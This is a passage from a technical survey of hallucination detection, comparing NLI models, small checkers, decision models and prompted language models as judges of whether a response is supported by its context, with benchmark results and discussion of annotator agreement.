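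Glover and colleagues learned from Laban and colleagues that the published thresholds for the maximum-and-mean version came from the test data, which usually inflates results. They also noticed that the public code subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, although the paper describes using entailment alone. With thresholds from separate data, they got 69.0% with the subtraction and 75.1% without it.

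### Why the highest contradiction score causes false alarms

SummaC, as its paper describes it, measures only support. To find contradictions too, a developer could keep each response sentence's highest probability of contradiction across the context sentences, since one conflicting sentence should be enough. Welleck and colleagues did this with chatbot personas, which have only a few sentences each. Longer contexts are a problem because models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI often label unrelated sentences as contradictions. The articles in the test set of Kryściński and colleagues average 33 sentences, most of which are unrelated to any particular claim.

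Every additional sentence is another chance for a false contradiction. If a model wrongly labels 2% of unrelated sentences as contradictions, and its mistakes are independent, comparing a claim with 33 such sentences will produce at least one false contradiction about 49% of the time (1 − 0.98³³ ≈ 0.49). False entailments can accumulate too, but they are probably less common, because an unrelated sentence rarely looks like evidence for a claim.

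Splitting the context also removes the information that shows what a sentence is about. Suppose the clinic's website says, "The pharmacy next door has a different owner. It is closed on Mondays." On its own, the second sentence seems to contradict "The clinic is open on Mondays", because an NLI model tends to treat "it" as the clinic. This is the same problem as in the two boats example, and splitting a document creates it even when the full text is clear.

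I don't know of a direct test of the highest-contradiction rule, but Glover and colleagues studied a related method, which subtracts the contradiction score from the entailment score for each pair of sentences before taking the maximum. The subtraction lowered performance by 6.1 percentage points when the premise was a single sentence, but by only 0.6 when it was the whole article. This would be expected if contradiction scores are less reliable for isolated sentences, although the subtraction could also have hurt performance for other reasons.

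Contradiction scores can still be useful. Laban and colleagues trained their learned version on contradiction scores alone and got 72.5%, compared with 74.4% for entailment scores. With two other NLI models, the two kinds of score did equally well. The learned version can use the number of context sentences that seem to conflict with a claim, so one stray score affects the result less than it does with a maximum.

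### How much of the context should the premise contain?

Zhang and colleagues used shared words to estimate how often a summary sentence combines several sentences of the document. In the four datasets they describe in most detail, between 18% and 48% of summary sentences did. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences spanned more than five sentences of the document, so using paragraphs as premises would not solve the problem.

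One solution is to choose a fixed number of relevant sentences, such as the best five, and join them into a premise. But some claims need only one sentence, and the other four may distract the model. INFUSE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, instead chooses a different number for each claim:

1. Rank the context sentences by how strongly they entail the response sentence, plus how strongly the response sentence entails them.
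2. Use the top sentence as the premise and record the probability of neutral.
3. Add the next sentence to the premise and compute the probabilities again.
4. Stop when the probability of neutral no longer falls, and use the probability of entailment from just before that point.

The reverse direction in step 1 helps find sentences that support only part of a claim. "Dr Osei works on Tuesdays" doesn't entail "Dr Osei works on Tuesdays and Thursdays", but the longer sentence entails the shorter one, which shows they are related.

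INFUSE can use the probability of neutral to decide when to stop adding sentences, because neutral means that the premise neither supports nor rules out the claim. Suppose the claim is that the clinic has a doctor for children on Tuesdays, again with invented numbers. With only the sentence about Dr Osei's working day, the probability of neutral might be 0.78. Adding the sentence about treating children might lower it to 0.06 and raise entailment to 0.93. If adding the opening hours then raises neutral to 0.09, INFUSE stops and returns the earlier entailment score of 0.93. The same rule works for contradictions, since a sentence that rules out the claim also lowers the probability of neutral.

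INFUSE can stop too early. If a claim needs three sentences and the second doesn't help without the third, adding the second won't lower the probability of neutral, so INFUSE will stop before it reaches the third. It also takes more computation, because it compares each pair of sentences in both directions and then runs the model again for each longer premise.

Zhang and colleagues tested INFUSE on news summaries and on five harder kinds of summary. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The last column shows a version that also splits each summary sentence into shorter ones:

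| Summaries of | Whole document | SummaC, maximum and mean | INFUSE | INFUSE with shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (XSum) | 72.8 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| News (CNN/Daily Mail) | 64.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| Chemistry papers | 50.2 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 59.3 |
| Other scientific papers | 62.8 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| Meetings | 37.1 | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| Government reports | 79.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
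| Several news articles at once | 44.8 | 50.2 | 53.2 | 49.4 |

INFUSE beat SummaC on six of the seven, but usually by only a few points. No method did much better than guessing on meetings and groups of news articles, so choosing the right sentences didn't make these NLI models usable there. The five harder tasks have only 563 summaries in total, so small differences on them are uncertain. The learned version of SummaC did worse on average than the simple one (60.5 vs. 63.8), probably because its training examples all came from news.

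With whole documents as premises, the model gave most faithful sentences a probability of entailment close to zero. Long premises can therefore cause false rejections as well as false acceptances like the one with a probability of 0.91. INFUSE still gave some unfaithful sentences scores close to 1, usually when they repeated the document's wording with a few words changed or in a different order. Choosing a better premise therefore doesn't stop the model from relying on word overlap, the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had found.

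The best premise length also depends on the NLI model. Glover and colleagues kept the summary split into sentences and compared three lengths on the SummaC benchmark. "Whole article" here means up to 500 tokens:

| NLI model's main training data | One sentence | Several best-matching sentences | Whole article |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 74.3% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Adversarial NLI | 72.7% | 73.2% | 60.6% |
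| MultiNLI and VitaminC | 75.1% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

A developer who changes the NLI model should therefore test the premise length again. The results also depend on how the scores are evaluated. On one of the six datasets, Glover and colleagues also compared the scores with people's more detailed ratings, and by that measure the whole article did slightly worse than the shorter premises. The evidence on response length is more consistent, with single sentences generally working better than a whole summary.

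### What gets lost when a response becomes a list of claims?

A single sentence can still contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues discuss a one-sentence summary that says Lufthansa has gone to court again over a pilots' strike that could force it to cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article mentions the legal challenge but not the 1,000 flights, and the summary had a very low entailment score against every sentence in the article. Zhang and colleagues then split the summary in two. Against the article's sentence about the legal challenge, the half about that challenge scored about twenty times higher than the whole summary had. The half about the flights still scored low. Splitting shows which claim is unsupported and keeps it from lowering the score of the supported one.

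Splitting doesn't always make the final verdict more accurate. In the results above, it helped with scientific papers, where sentences carry a lot of information, but hurt with CNN/Daily Mail and groups of news articles, where summaries mostly copy the source. Glover and colleagues split news summaries into single-fact statements and also found no benefit. With single-sentence premises, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 71.4%. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they combined the parts differently, but in both, splitting short, simple sentences mainly added noise.

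Some of that noise comes from bad splits, such as a claim that begins with "he" and no longer says who he is. Software can fix many of these by replacing pronouns with names before it splits the text, as Glover and colleagues did. But a perfect list of true claims can still come from a false sentence. Suppose the website says that Dr Osei sees adults on Tuesdays and children on Thursdays, and the response says, "Dr Osei sees children on Tuesdays." A program might split this into two claims:

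- Dr Osei sees children.
- Dr Osei works on Tuesdays.

The website supports both, but the response is wrong because it connects them. Conditions and causes can disappear in the same way. If "The insurer pays if the driver reports the accident within a day" is split into "The insurer pays" and "The driver reports the accident within a day", neither claim follows from the original sentence. Judging each piece separately, as Srikanth and Rudinger do, can also label every piece neutral when the premise contradicts the sentence as a whole.

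Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, judge overlapping pieces of a sentence. They divide "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard" into "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard", but also judge longer pieces such as "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard". A developer could similarly check each claim in a response and then the full sentence. If the context supports every claim but not the sentence, the error may be in how the sentence connects them.

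### From part labels to a whole label

Stacey and colleagues combine the labels of the pieces with three rules:

- If the premise contradicts any piece, the whole hypothesis is a contradiction.
- If there is no contradiction but at least one piece is neutral, the whole is neutral.
- If every piece is an entailment, so is the whole.

In the surfboard example, the premise says that the man in the black wetsuit is walking out of the water. "Carrying a surfboard" is the only neutral part of the hypothesis, so the whole hypothesis is neutral, and that phrase explains the label.

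SNLI has labels only for whole hypotheses, so during training they also applied the rules in reverse, using each hypothesis's label to infer what must be true of its pieces. Srikanth and Rudinger later used these reversed rules to test consistency. A contradiction label gives no information about whether any piece is neutral, so the model learns to detect neutral pieces without using the contradiction examples. The model was almost as accurate on SNLI as one that judges the whole hypothesis at once.

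The rules give a response the lowest label among its claims, where entailment is highest and contradiction is lowest. One fabricated claim therefore keeps the response from being labeled entailment even if the rest are true, but one claim mistakenly labeled contradiction makes the whole response a contradiction. Errors in how the split handles connections between claims also carry over to the final label. These errors do less harm in SNLI, where a hypothesis is one short caption, than in a response with thirty claims.

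Zhang and colleagues mix the rules, taking the minimum over the parts of a sentence but the mean over the sentences of a summary. One invented detail therefore gives its sentence a low score, but that sentence may barely lower the score of a long summary. Glover and colleagues take the mean at both levels. The NLI method in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of ways to detect hallucinations, also uses averaging. It splits a response into claims, finds the most relevant passage for each one, and averages the probabilities of entailment. A response with one invented claim and nine fully supported ones would get a hallucination score of only 0.1 out of 1.

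The average claim score is reasonable for comparing two chatbots over thousands of responses, because it estimates how much of their output the context supports. The lowest-scoring claim is more useful for deciding whether to show one response to a patient.

### Judging two documents with a question in mind

Another approach keeps both texts whole but compares them on one aspect at a time. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the premise "Jack is working in the park" and the hypothesis "Jack is sleeping in the park". The usual label is contradiction. But if the question is "Where is Jack?", the label should be entailment, because he is in the park in both sentences.

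This matters more for documents, which often agree on some points and conflict on others. In one example, a Wikipedia article and a biography written by a language model both say that Lanny Flaherty is an American actor, but the article says he was born on July 27, 1942, and the biography says December 18, 1949. The article entails the biography's claim about his profession but not its claim about his date of birth. A single label for the whole biography would have to be "not entailment", which wouldn't show what the biography got right.

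Canby and colleagues converted four existing datasets to this format and tested five language models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the models' average balanced accuracies when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Task | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer texts based on SNLI pairs | 69.2% | 54.6% |
| Do two retrieved documents conflict? | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| Do retrieved documents support an answer? | 72.6% | 67.8% |
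| Does Wikipedia support a generated biography? | 79.8% | 59.5% |

Some of the improvement from showing the model the question comes from the test's design. Each pair of biographies comes with an average of 28 questions, and the right label differs between them, so a model that doesn't see the question can't get them all right. Even a program that always gave the most common label for each pair would score only 75%. For answers based on retrieved documents, the question helped less, probably because the answer already shows what the question was. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers checked small samples, they agreed with 76% to 94% of the labels, depending on the dataset.

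Answering the question separately from each document and then comparing only the two answers loses information in the same way that splitting does. Suppose one text says that the only girl in the class won the track meet, and the other says that Charlotte, the only girl in the class, won it. The answers to "Who won?" might be "the only girl in the class" and "Charlotte", and nobody could tell from these alone that they refer to the same person. On answers based on retrieved documents, this method scored 58.8%, compared with 72.6% for models that saw the full texts.

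Comparing answers to questions can still work when the answers are simple. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, used a program to write questions about a summary, answered them from both the summary and the article, and measured how similar the answers were. In one example, the summary says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, but the article says that Joel Moon did, so the question "Who scored their first try of the season?" has a different answer in each text. The method chose the correct summary for 72.1% of the 373 sentences from Falke and colleagues, which was better than the NLI models that Falke and colleagues had tested, but worse than five of the six that Barrantes and Herudek tested.

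A judge can find only the errors that its questions cover. Suppose a patient asks when the clinic is open, and the chatbot gives the right hours but adds an invented detail, that Dr Osei speaks Spanish. A judge that considers only the patient's question should return entailment. To catch the invented detail, the developer also needs a question about which languages Dr Osei speaks. For the biographies, Canby and colleagues had a language model turn each claim into a question. The judge is then given the full texts, but it still depends on an earlier program to find every claim.

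## How accurate are the judges, and have general language models replaced NLI models?

Developers split and recombined texts because their NLI models were trained on short captions. They can now ask a general language model whether a document supports a response, or use a small checker trained on pairs of documents and claims. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how often each one accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones.

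### How do researchers test a judge?

To test a judge, researchers collect responses from language models, have people decide whether the context supports each one, and compare the judge's verdicts with the human ones. Ideally, the errors in the responses are ones the models made without being told to. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) instead used GPT-4o to make subtle changes to correct answers. A judge that does well on this data can detect GPT-4o's edits, but may still miss the errors a legal chatbot makes on its own.

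Plain accuracy is misleading when most claims are supported. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, present a small checker of that name and give its results on one test set:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 984 | 282 |
| Supported claims | 1,396 | 13,649 |

HalluGuard judged 89.7% of these claims correctly. A judge that accepted every claim would have scored 92.2% without catching any of the unsupported ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. HalluGuard caught 77.7% of the unsupported claims and accepted 90.7% of the supported ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 84%.

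Another common measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HalluGuard's recall is 0.78 but its precision is only 0.41, which gives an F1 of 0.54. Most of its flags are false alarms, and a balanced accuracy of 84% does not show that.

When a judge returns a score rather than a verdict, researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen unsupported item as less supported than a randomly chosen supported one. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses the judge has to pick one, and should do so on data outside the test set. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), the learned version of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 70.3% on one group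 of news summaries when each dataset in the group had its own threshold, but only 61.0% with one threshold for the whole group. A developer with no labeled examples of their own is in an even worse position, because they can't tune a threshold to their data.

### What did the annotators judge?

The early test collections reused existing datasets. TRUE combined eleven, and AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues built, combined nine datasets of news summaries. Some annotators of those nine datasets had chosen between "consistent" and "inconsistent", some had given a rating from 1 to 5, and others had marked the words that were wrong. Tang and colleagues converted all these judgments to two labels.

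They also sorted the summaries by the age of the program that wrote them. On summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, the learned version of SummaC scored 78.9% on those by older programs and 70.3% on those by the best programs of the time. QAFactEval, which compares answers to questions about the two texts, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. The older programs made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves. A judge's published accuracy can therefore go out of date as the models it checks start making subtler mistakes.

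The benchmark LLM-AggreFact, which Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett introduced in 2024, is still in use. Its test set has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, including news and meeting summaries, Wikipedia sentences and answers to questions. Each claim has a human label for whether its accompanying document supports it, and contradicted claims count as unsupported. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the datasets, so the smallest, with 358 claims, counts as much as the largest, with 16,371.

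The largest is RAGTruth, a set of responses by six language models that had to answer questions, summarize news or describe structured data. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) explains that RAGTruth's annotators marked the exact words that the source doesn't support. They also separated "evident conflict" with the source from "baseless information", which is the difference between contradiction and neutral, but most tests of judges merge the two categories.

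FaithBench, from 2024, is deliberately harder. It uses expert-labeled summaries chosen because popular detectors disagreed on them. The best detectors then available were right about half the time. That figure mainly reflects how the summaries were chosen, so it can't be compared with a score on ordinary responses.

### The latest standings

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each answer in a list the user supplies, instead of writing text. If a user asks whether a document supports a claim, the model might return 0.93 for yes and 0.07 for no. This is much like the output of an NLI model, except that the user can choose any question and any set of answers.

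Decision models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact in mid-November 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*. The table combines their figures with older ones from Bergeron and colleagues. All are balanced accuracies in percent:

| Judge | Kind | Average | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimble v4 max (27B) | Decision model | 79.5 | 90.5 | 60.4 |
| Clef (27B) | Decision model | 79.0 | 87.3 | 59.0 |
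| Jev | Decision model | 78.7 | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | Prompted model | 77.6 | 85.9 | 60.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B | Small checker | 77.4 | 84.0 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted model | 77.2 | 86.1 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 75.9 | 84.3 | 59.6 |
| HalluGuard 4B | Small checker | 75.7 | 84.0 | 60.0 |

MiniCheck, released together with the benchmark, was trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. HalluGuard was also trained on artificial data, for which Bergeron and colleagues had a language model write claims for 86,024 web documents. Half of the claims followed from the document, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter went beyond it. These correspond to the three NLI labels, although HalluGuard itself gives only two verdicts.

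The best average is only about two points above MiniCheck's, although general language models have improved greatly since 2024. Hobbs and Hinson tested an unnamed general-purpose frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims, and it scored 79.6%.

GauntletScore, the company's own product, has two decision models and this general model answer questions about each part of a claim. It counts a contradiction only if two of the three agree. It scored 79.5% on the full test set, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 80.5%, so its accuracy isn't statistically distinguishable from that of the leading decision models. The company was testing its own system, but it froze the system before the test and published its individual predictions. GauntletScore's clearest advantage was on multi-sentence summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, where it scored 76.5% and the next best system scored 70.1%. Checking a claim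 part by part may help more with such summaries than with single sentences.

A much smaller model appears to do nearly as well. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict, and it scored 78.1%. However, its training examples came from LLM-AggreFact's development set, which draws on the same datasets as the test. On claims that require arithmetic, made from school math problems, it got 52.2% right and MiniCheck got 51.3%. Half of the claims were true, so both scores were close to chance.

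### The same sentences for every judge

LLM-AggreFact's current table has no plain NLI model near the top, and different teams ran the other judges with different prompts. Bouke gave several methods the same sentences and contexts from three test sets. From RAGTruth, the study used 600 responses, half of them with a hallucination, and kept 1,591 sentences for the test, of which 213 were unsupported. These are the AUCs for the best version of each method:

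| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore, a small checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted 14B model | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| Context sensitivity | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

The prompted model, with only 14 billion parameters, was the best on all three. It needed about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck, for a gain of 0.02 on RAGTruth and 0.09 on meeting summaries.

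Context sensitivity, the method that Bouke was mainly studying, needs no training on labeled claims. A language model computes how probable each sentence of the response is, once with the context and once without it:

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [log p(token with context) − log p(token without context)]

One method compares the probability a language model gives a sentence with and without the context. If the sentence depends on the context, removing the context should make it much less probable, so a small drop suggests that the sentence may be unsupported. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this method takes about 1/47 of the prompted judge's computation and gets an AUC of 0.717 on RAGTruth, about the same as the NLI model. It works badly for short factual answers, because a language model that learned the answer in training gives it a high probability with or without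 the document. Combining the NLI model with measures of this kind raised its AUC from 0.721 to 0.793, but adding them to MiniCheck with the full context or to the prompted judge didn't help.

The NLI model's poor result has more to do with its training data than with the three labels. Metry63, in *attest-grounding-large*, an individual developer's model card, reports results for 500 RAGTruth examples:

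| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model, as published | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| NLI model of the same size, trained on RAGTruth | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

To train a small model, Metry63 converted RAGTruth's annotations back into NLI labels. Sentences with an evident conflict became contradictions, those with baseless information became neutral, and the rest became entailments. After training on about 112,000 of these sentences, a model with 0.4 billion parameters matched Claude on F1. However, one person ran this test, and the training and test sentences came from the same corpus. The small model would probably lose more of its accuracy than Claude would on a different kind of document.

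*InFi-Check* (2026) reports average scores over six test sets of 81.4% for MiniCheck and 83.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two were within about three points of each other on four of the sets, but MiniCheck was 6 and 11 points behind on the other two.

### Detectors that look inside the model

A developer who runs the language model that writes the responses can also look for signs of hallucination in the model itself. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such detectors on 17 datasets, with responses from four open models. Some detectors generate several responses and check whether they agree, others use the probabilities of the words, and others learn from the model's internal activations. On RAGTruth, the best detector for each model had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.84. These detectors all used internal activations, so they cannot be used on a model that a company offers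 only through an online service.

OpenHalDet includes an NLI model, but only to compare a response with other responses to the same prompt. The model's AUC on RAGTruth was between 0.61 and 0.71. These scores are weak evidence of how well NLI models compare a response with its context.

GPT-4o-mini, rather than people, produced the labels in OpenHalDet. When Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge LLM-AggreFact's development set, it disagreed with the human labels on about 21% of the claims. It may have been more accurate in OpenHalDet, where it could see reference answers, but small differences between the detectors' scores could easily come from errors in the labels.

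### What do the judges get wrong?

The untrained NLI model in Metry63's test caught nearly every hallucination, but about half of its flags were false alarms, as one would expect from a model that accepts a claim only when the context states it almost directly.

Small checkers often make the opposite mistake. Rao and colleagues found that their model's most frequent error on LLM-AggreFact was accepting unsupported claims that repeat the document's wording, the same shortcut that HANS exposed in NLI models. The model also had trouble when the evidence was in several places. On scientific claims, it more often erred by rejecting claims that the text supported.

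Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, prompted four large models from 2024 to list every error in a summary. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67. The errors the models missed were most often true details that the source didn't contain. For example, an article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly adds that the asteroid was Ryugu. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o detected 88.1% of the replacements. It had apparently accepted the originals because they matched facts it had learned in training.

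The models also wrongly flagged information that a summary had left out, even though they were instructed to check only what it stated. Another common cause of wrong flags was failing to recognize that a statement followed from the text.

The models gave better yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary was consistent when the prompt asked them to list all the errors first. When asked only for the verdict, they overlooked more errors.

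### Equal scores, different mistakes

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared five decision models with one general model, GPT-6 Sol. Part of their test consisted of 2,675 RAGTruth responses, 943 of them with a hallucination. Three of the six judges tied:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Total cost |
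|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination. At these rates, GPT-6 Sol would flag about 353 responses and miss 6 hallucinations, while Decider would flag about 97 and miss 31 or 32. A hospital with staff to review the flags should prefer GPT-6 Sol. A company that blocks flagged answers automatically might prefer Decider, because GPT-6 Sol would block more than a quarter of the answers without hallucinations.

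The other three decision models did worse. Clef scored 68.2%, although it scored 87.3% on RAGTruth in the LLM-AggreFact table. One likely reason is that LLM-AggreFact presents single claims, while Liu and colleagues presented whole responses, in which one bad phrase is easier to miss. The prompts also differed. A leaderboard score therefore doesn't carry over to a different unit of text, even from the same corpus.

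GPT-6 Sol clearly outperformed the best decision model on other tasks, by about 4 points at finding contradictions within a text and by about 8 at checking whether a response followed its instructions.

A judge's stated confidence is only a limited guide to whether its verdict is correct. Across the study's five types of hallucination, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. The decision models were also overconfident, though most were less so than GPT-6 Sol.

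Confidence can still help decide which cases to send to a second model. Liu and colleagues accepted the most confident judgments from Decider, their best decision model on RAGTruth, and passed the remaining cases to another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, about two points above GPT-6 Sol, at no more than about 3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same responses they tested on, which inflates the result, but choosing it on separate responses lowered balanced accuracy by at most about half a point.

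Hobbs and Hinson also avoided some calls to their general model in this way. Their two decision models both accepted 5,911 claims with high confidence, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. This accuracy is less impressive because more than half of the test claims come from RAGTruth, where about 92% of claims are supported.

### How far do people agree, and what ceiling does that set?

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on who they are and what they mark. The reported kappas in AggreFact's nine datasets range from 0.34 to 0.81. The lowest comes from crowdworkers who judged single sentences, but two experts who marked individual words in another dataset reached only 0.35 and 0.45 on its two kinds of summary. When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates, they found 100 summaries with different labels in different datasets and decided on the labels themselves.

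Annotators also overlook errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest possible errors in an existing dataset, which people then accepted or rejected. These reviewers found an error in 128 of 500 summaries labelled "consistent". If their corrections are right, a perfect judge would have disagreed with the original labels on a quarter of the "consistent" summaries. Its balanced accuracy against those labels would have been at most about 87%, even if every "inconsistent" label was correct.

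The corrected labels aren't certain either. Two annotators agreed on 88% of the 150 examples they both checked (a kappa of 0.73), and the researchers dropped 181 summaries they couldn't decide how to label. The procedure may also favor language models as judges, since people looked most closely at what a language model had flagged.

If two careful people agree 88% of the time, a judge that matches one person's labels much more often than that has probably learned that person's habits. The highest score a judge can realistically reach varies across the datasets in a benchmark like LLM-AggreFact. On REVEAL, one of its eleven datasets, the best judges score about 90%. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, every judge in the table above scores between 59% and 61%. These judges include both prompted models and specialized checkers, and their sizes range from 4 billion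 parameters to some of the largest models of 2024. When such different systems score about the same, the most likely cause is a problem with the labels or with the documents the judges see. If so, better judges would raise the benchmark's average very little.

### Is there still a case for small models?

In each of these direct comparisons, general language models were more accurate than NLI models that hadn't been trained to check outputs. They haven't clearly surpassed the accuracy of models built for that task, which still cost far less to run.

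OCBC, a bank, chose to train its own. Poey, Liu and Zhong (2025), in *RAGulator*, describe checkers for responses based on its internal documents. They tested them on 570 responses that people had labeled by hand:

| Judge | AUC, sustainability documents | AUC, credit policy | Sentences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.817 | 0.757 | 3.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.869 | 0.898 | 9.8 |
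| RAGulator, based on DeBERTa | 0.870 | 0.901 | 19.1 |

The prompted model ran on four Nvidia H100 processors, while the small checkers needed only one older V100. The bank's language models receive more than two million requests a month, and its checker runs on each sentence before the user sees it. A bank also has good reasons not to send credit documents to another company.

Surprisingly, Poey and colleagues trained the checker on entailment and contradiction pairs from SNLI but left out the neutral ones, although the checker is meant to find unsupported claims. They created examples of such claims by pairing summaries with unrelated articles. These are easier to detect than an invented detail in an otherwise accurate answer, but the checker still did well on real responses.

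Price used to be the main reason to run a small checker. At the prices Liu and colleagues paid, two million checks would cost about $8,200 with GPT-6 Sol but about $70 with Decider, so a company that is free to send its documents elsewhere may no longer save much by training its own model. Privacy, speed and control are still good reasons to run one. A company that runs its own checker can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so its threshold stays valid.

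A large general model is the better choice when the verdict depends on arithmetic, evidence from many places, or rules the developer wants to set. The October 2026 labeling study changed what GPT-5.4 counted as a hallucination just by rewording the instructions. A developer would have to retrain MiniCheck to do the same.

### Which older results no longer hold?

Tang and colleagues found that early versions of ChatGPT were mostly worse judges than specialized methods. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries by the best programs of the time, with one threshold for all of them, the best ChatGPT prompts scored 56.3% and QuestEval scored 70.2%. This is no longer good evidence against prompted models, since the frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tested did as well as the best specialized systems.

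MiniCheck has also lost its lead. It was slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the 2025 table from Bergeron and colleagues, but it now trails both the decision models and the frontier model. People still cite the 2025 result as proof that a small checker can beat the largest models.

Advice about whether judges should reason step by step has also changed. When Tang and colleagues let ChatGPT reason step by step, its balanced accuracy on the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries fell from 66.2% to 49.7%. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised the average F1 of four larger models from 0.46 to 0.60. HalluGuard scores 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact with reasoning and 67.6% without it.

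Very small models are an exception unless they are trained to reason. Rao and colleagues started with a one-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 55.7% to 51.4% when they merely asked it to think step by step. Training it on written explanations raised its score to 78.1%, compared with 57.5% for training on verdicts alone. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of explanations, because the verdict-only version scored just 21.7% on a set of scientific claims, where guessing would score about 50%. Something other than poor judgment, such as answers in the wrong format, probably lowered its score.

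## Which responses do the labels misjudge, and what happens when verdicts become rewards?

A judge can apply the three labels exactly as defined and still reject a good response or accept a harmful one, so better judges won't fix every wrong verdict.

### True details that the context leaves out

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, describe a news article that mentions Kevin O'Malley without giving his job. A model's summary called him the Irish ambassador. The article doesn't establish this, so the right label is neutral and the claim is unsupported. Roit and colleagues consider the detail true but still think that the model shouldn't have added it. (A Kevin O'Malley was the US ambassador to Ireland. If this is the same man, "Irish ambassador" is misleading, which is a good reason not to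 accept such details from memory.)

Human raters found unsupported material in 39 of 100 summaries by the best summarization model. Of these, 28 contained an added detail such as a name, number, place or role. The NLI model had accepted most of the additions, perhaps because it relied on memory.

One fix is to use two verdicts. The judge first compares each claim with the context, then checks the unsupported claims against a larger source, such as the web. The developer then decides whether a claim that is true but unsupported by the context counts as a failure.

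### Reasonable inferences and overstatements

The neutral label covers both invented claims and conclusions a careful reader could draw. *X-PARADE* (2023), a dataset of paragraph pairs from Wikipedia articles in different languages, separates the two. Its annotators marked each part of one paragraph as the same as the other paragraph, new, or "inferable". In one pair, the Spanish paragraph says that hares fight only in the mating season and that male European hares hardly eat during this period, in spring. The English paragraph says that the European brown hare "changes its behavior in spring". No Spanish sentence says this, but a reader can work it out by connecting the two facts.

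Annotators often disagreed about such inferences. On a kappa-like scale, their agreement was between 0.53 and 0.66 on whether a sentence contained new information, but only 0.16 to 0.25 on whether it contained something inferable. The researchers generally kept the "inferable" label if even one annotator had chosen it. When they reviewed 41 disputed cases, they agreed with the label in 29, so the other annotators had probably missed many of the inferences. A judge that uses this label should write out the inference so somebody can check it.

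An overstatement claims more than the context supports. Suppose a clinic's website says that some patients get same-day appointments, and the chatbot says that all patients do. On a strict reading, the chatbot's claim is neutral because "some" doesn't rule out "all", but it isn't a pure invention. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes the label "partial support" for a source that supports only a narrower claim. The label also suggests correcting the response by narrowing the claim.

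### Sentences that assert little or nothing

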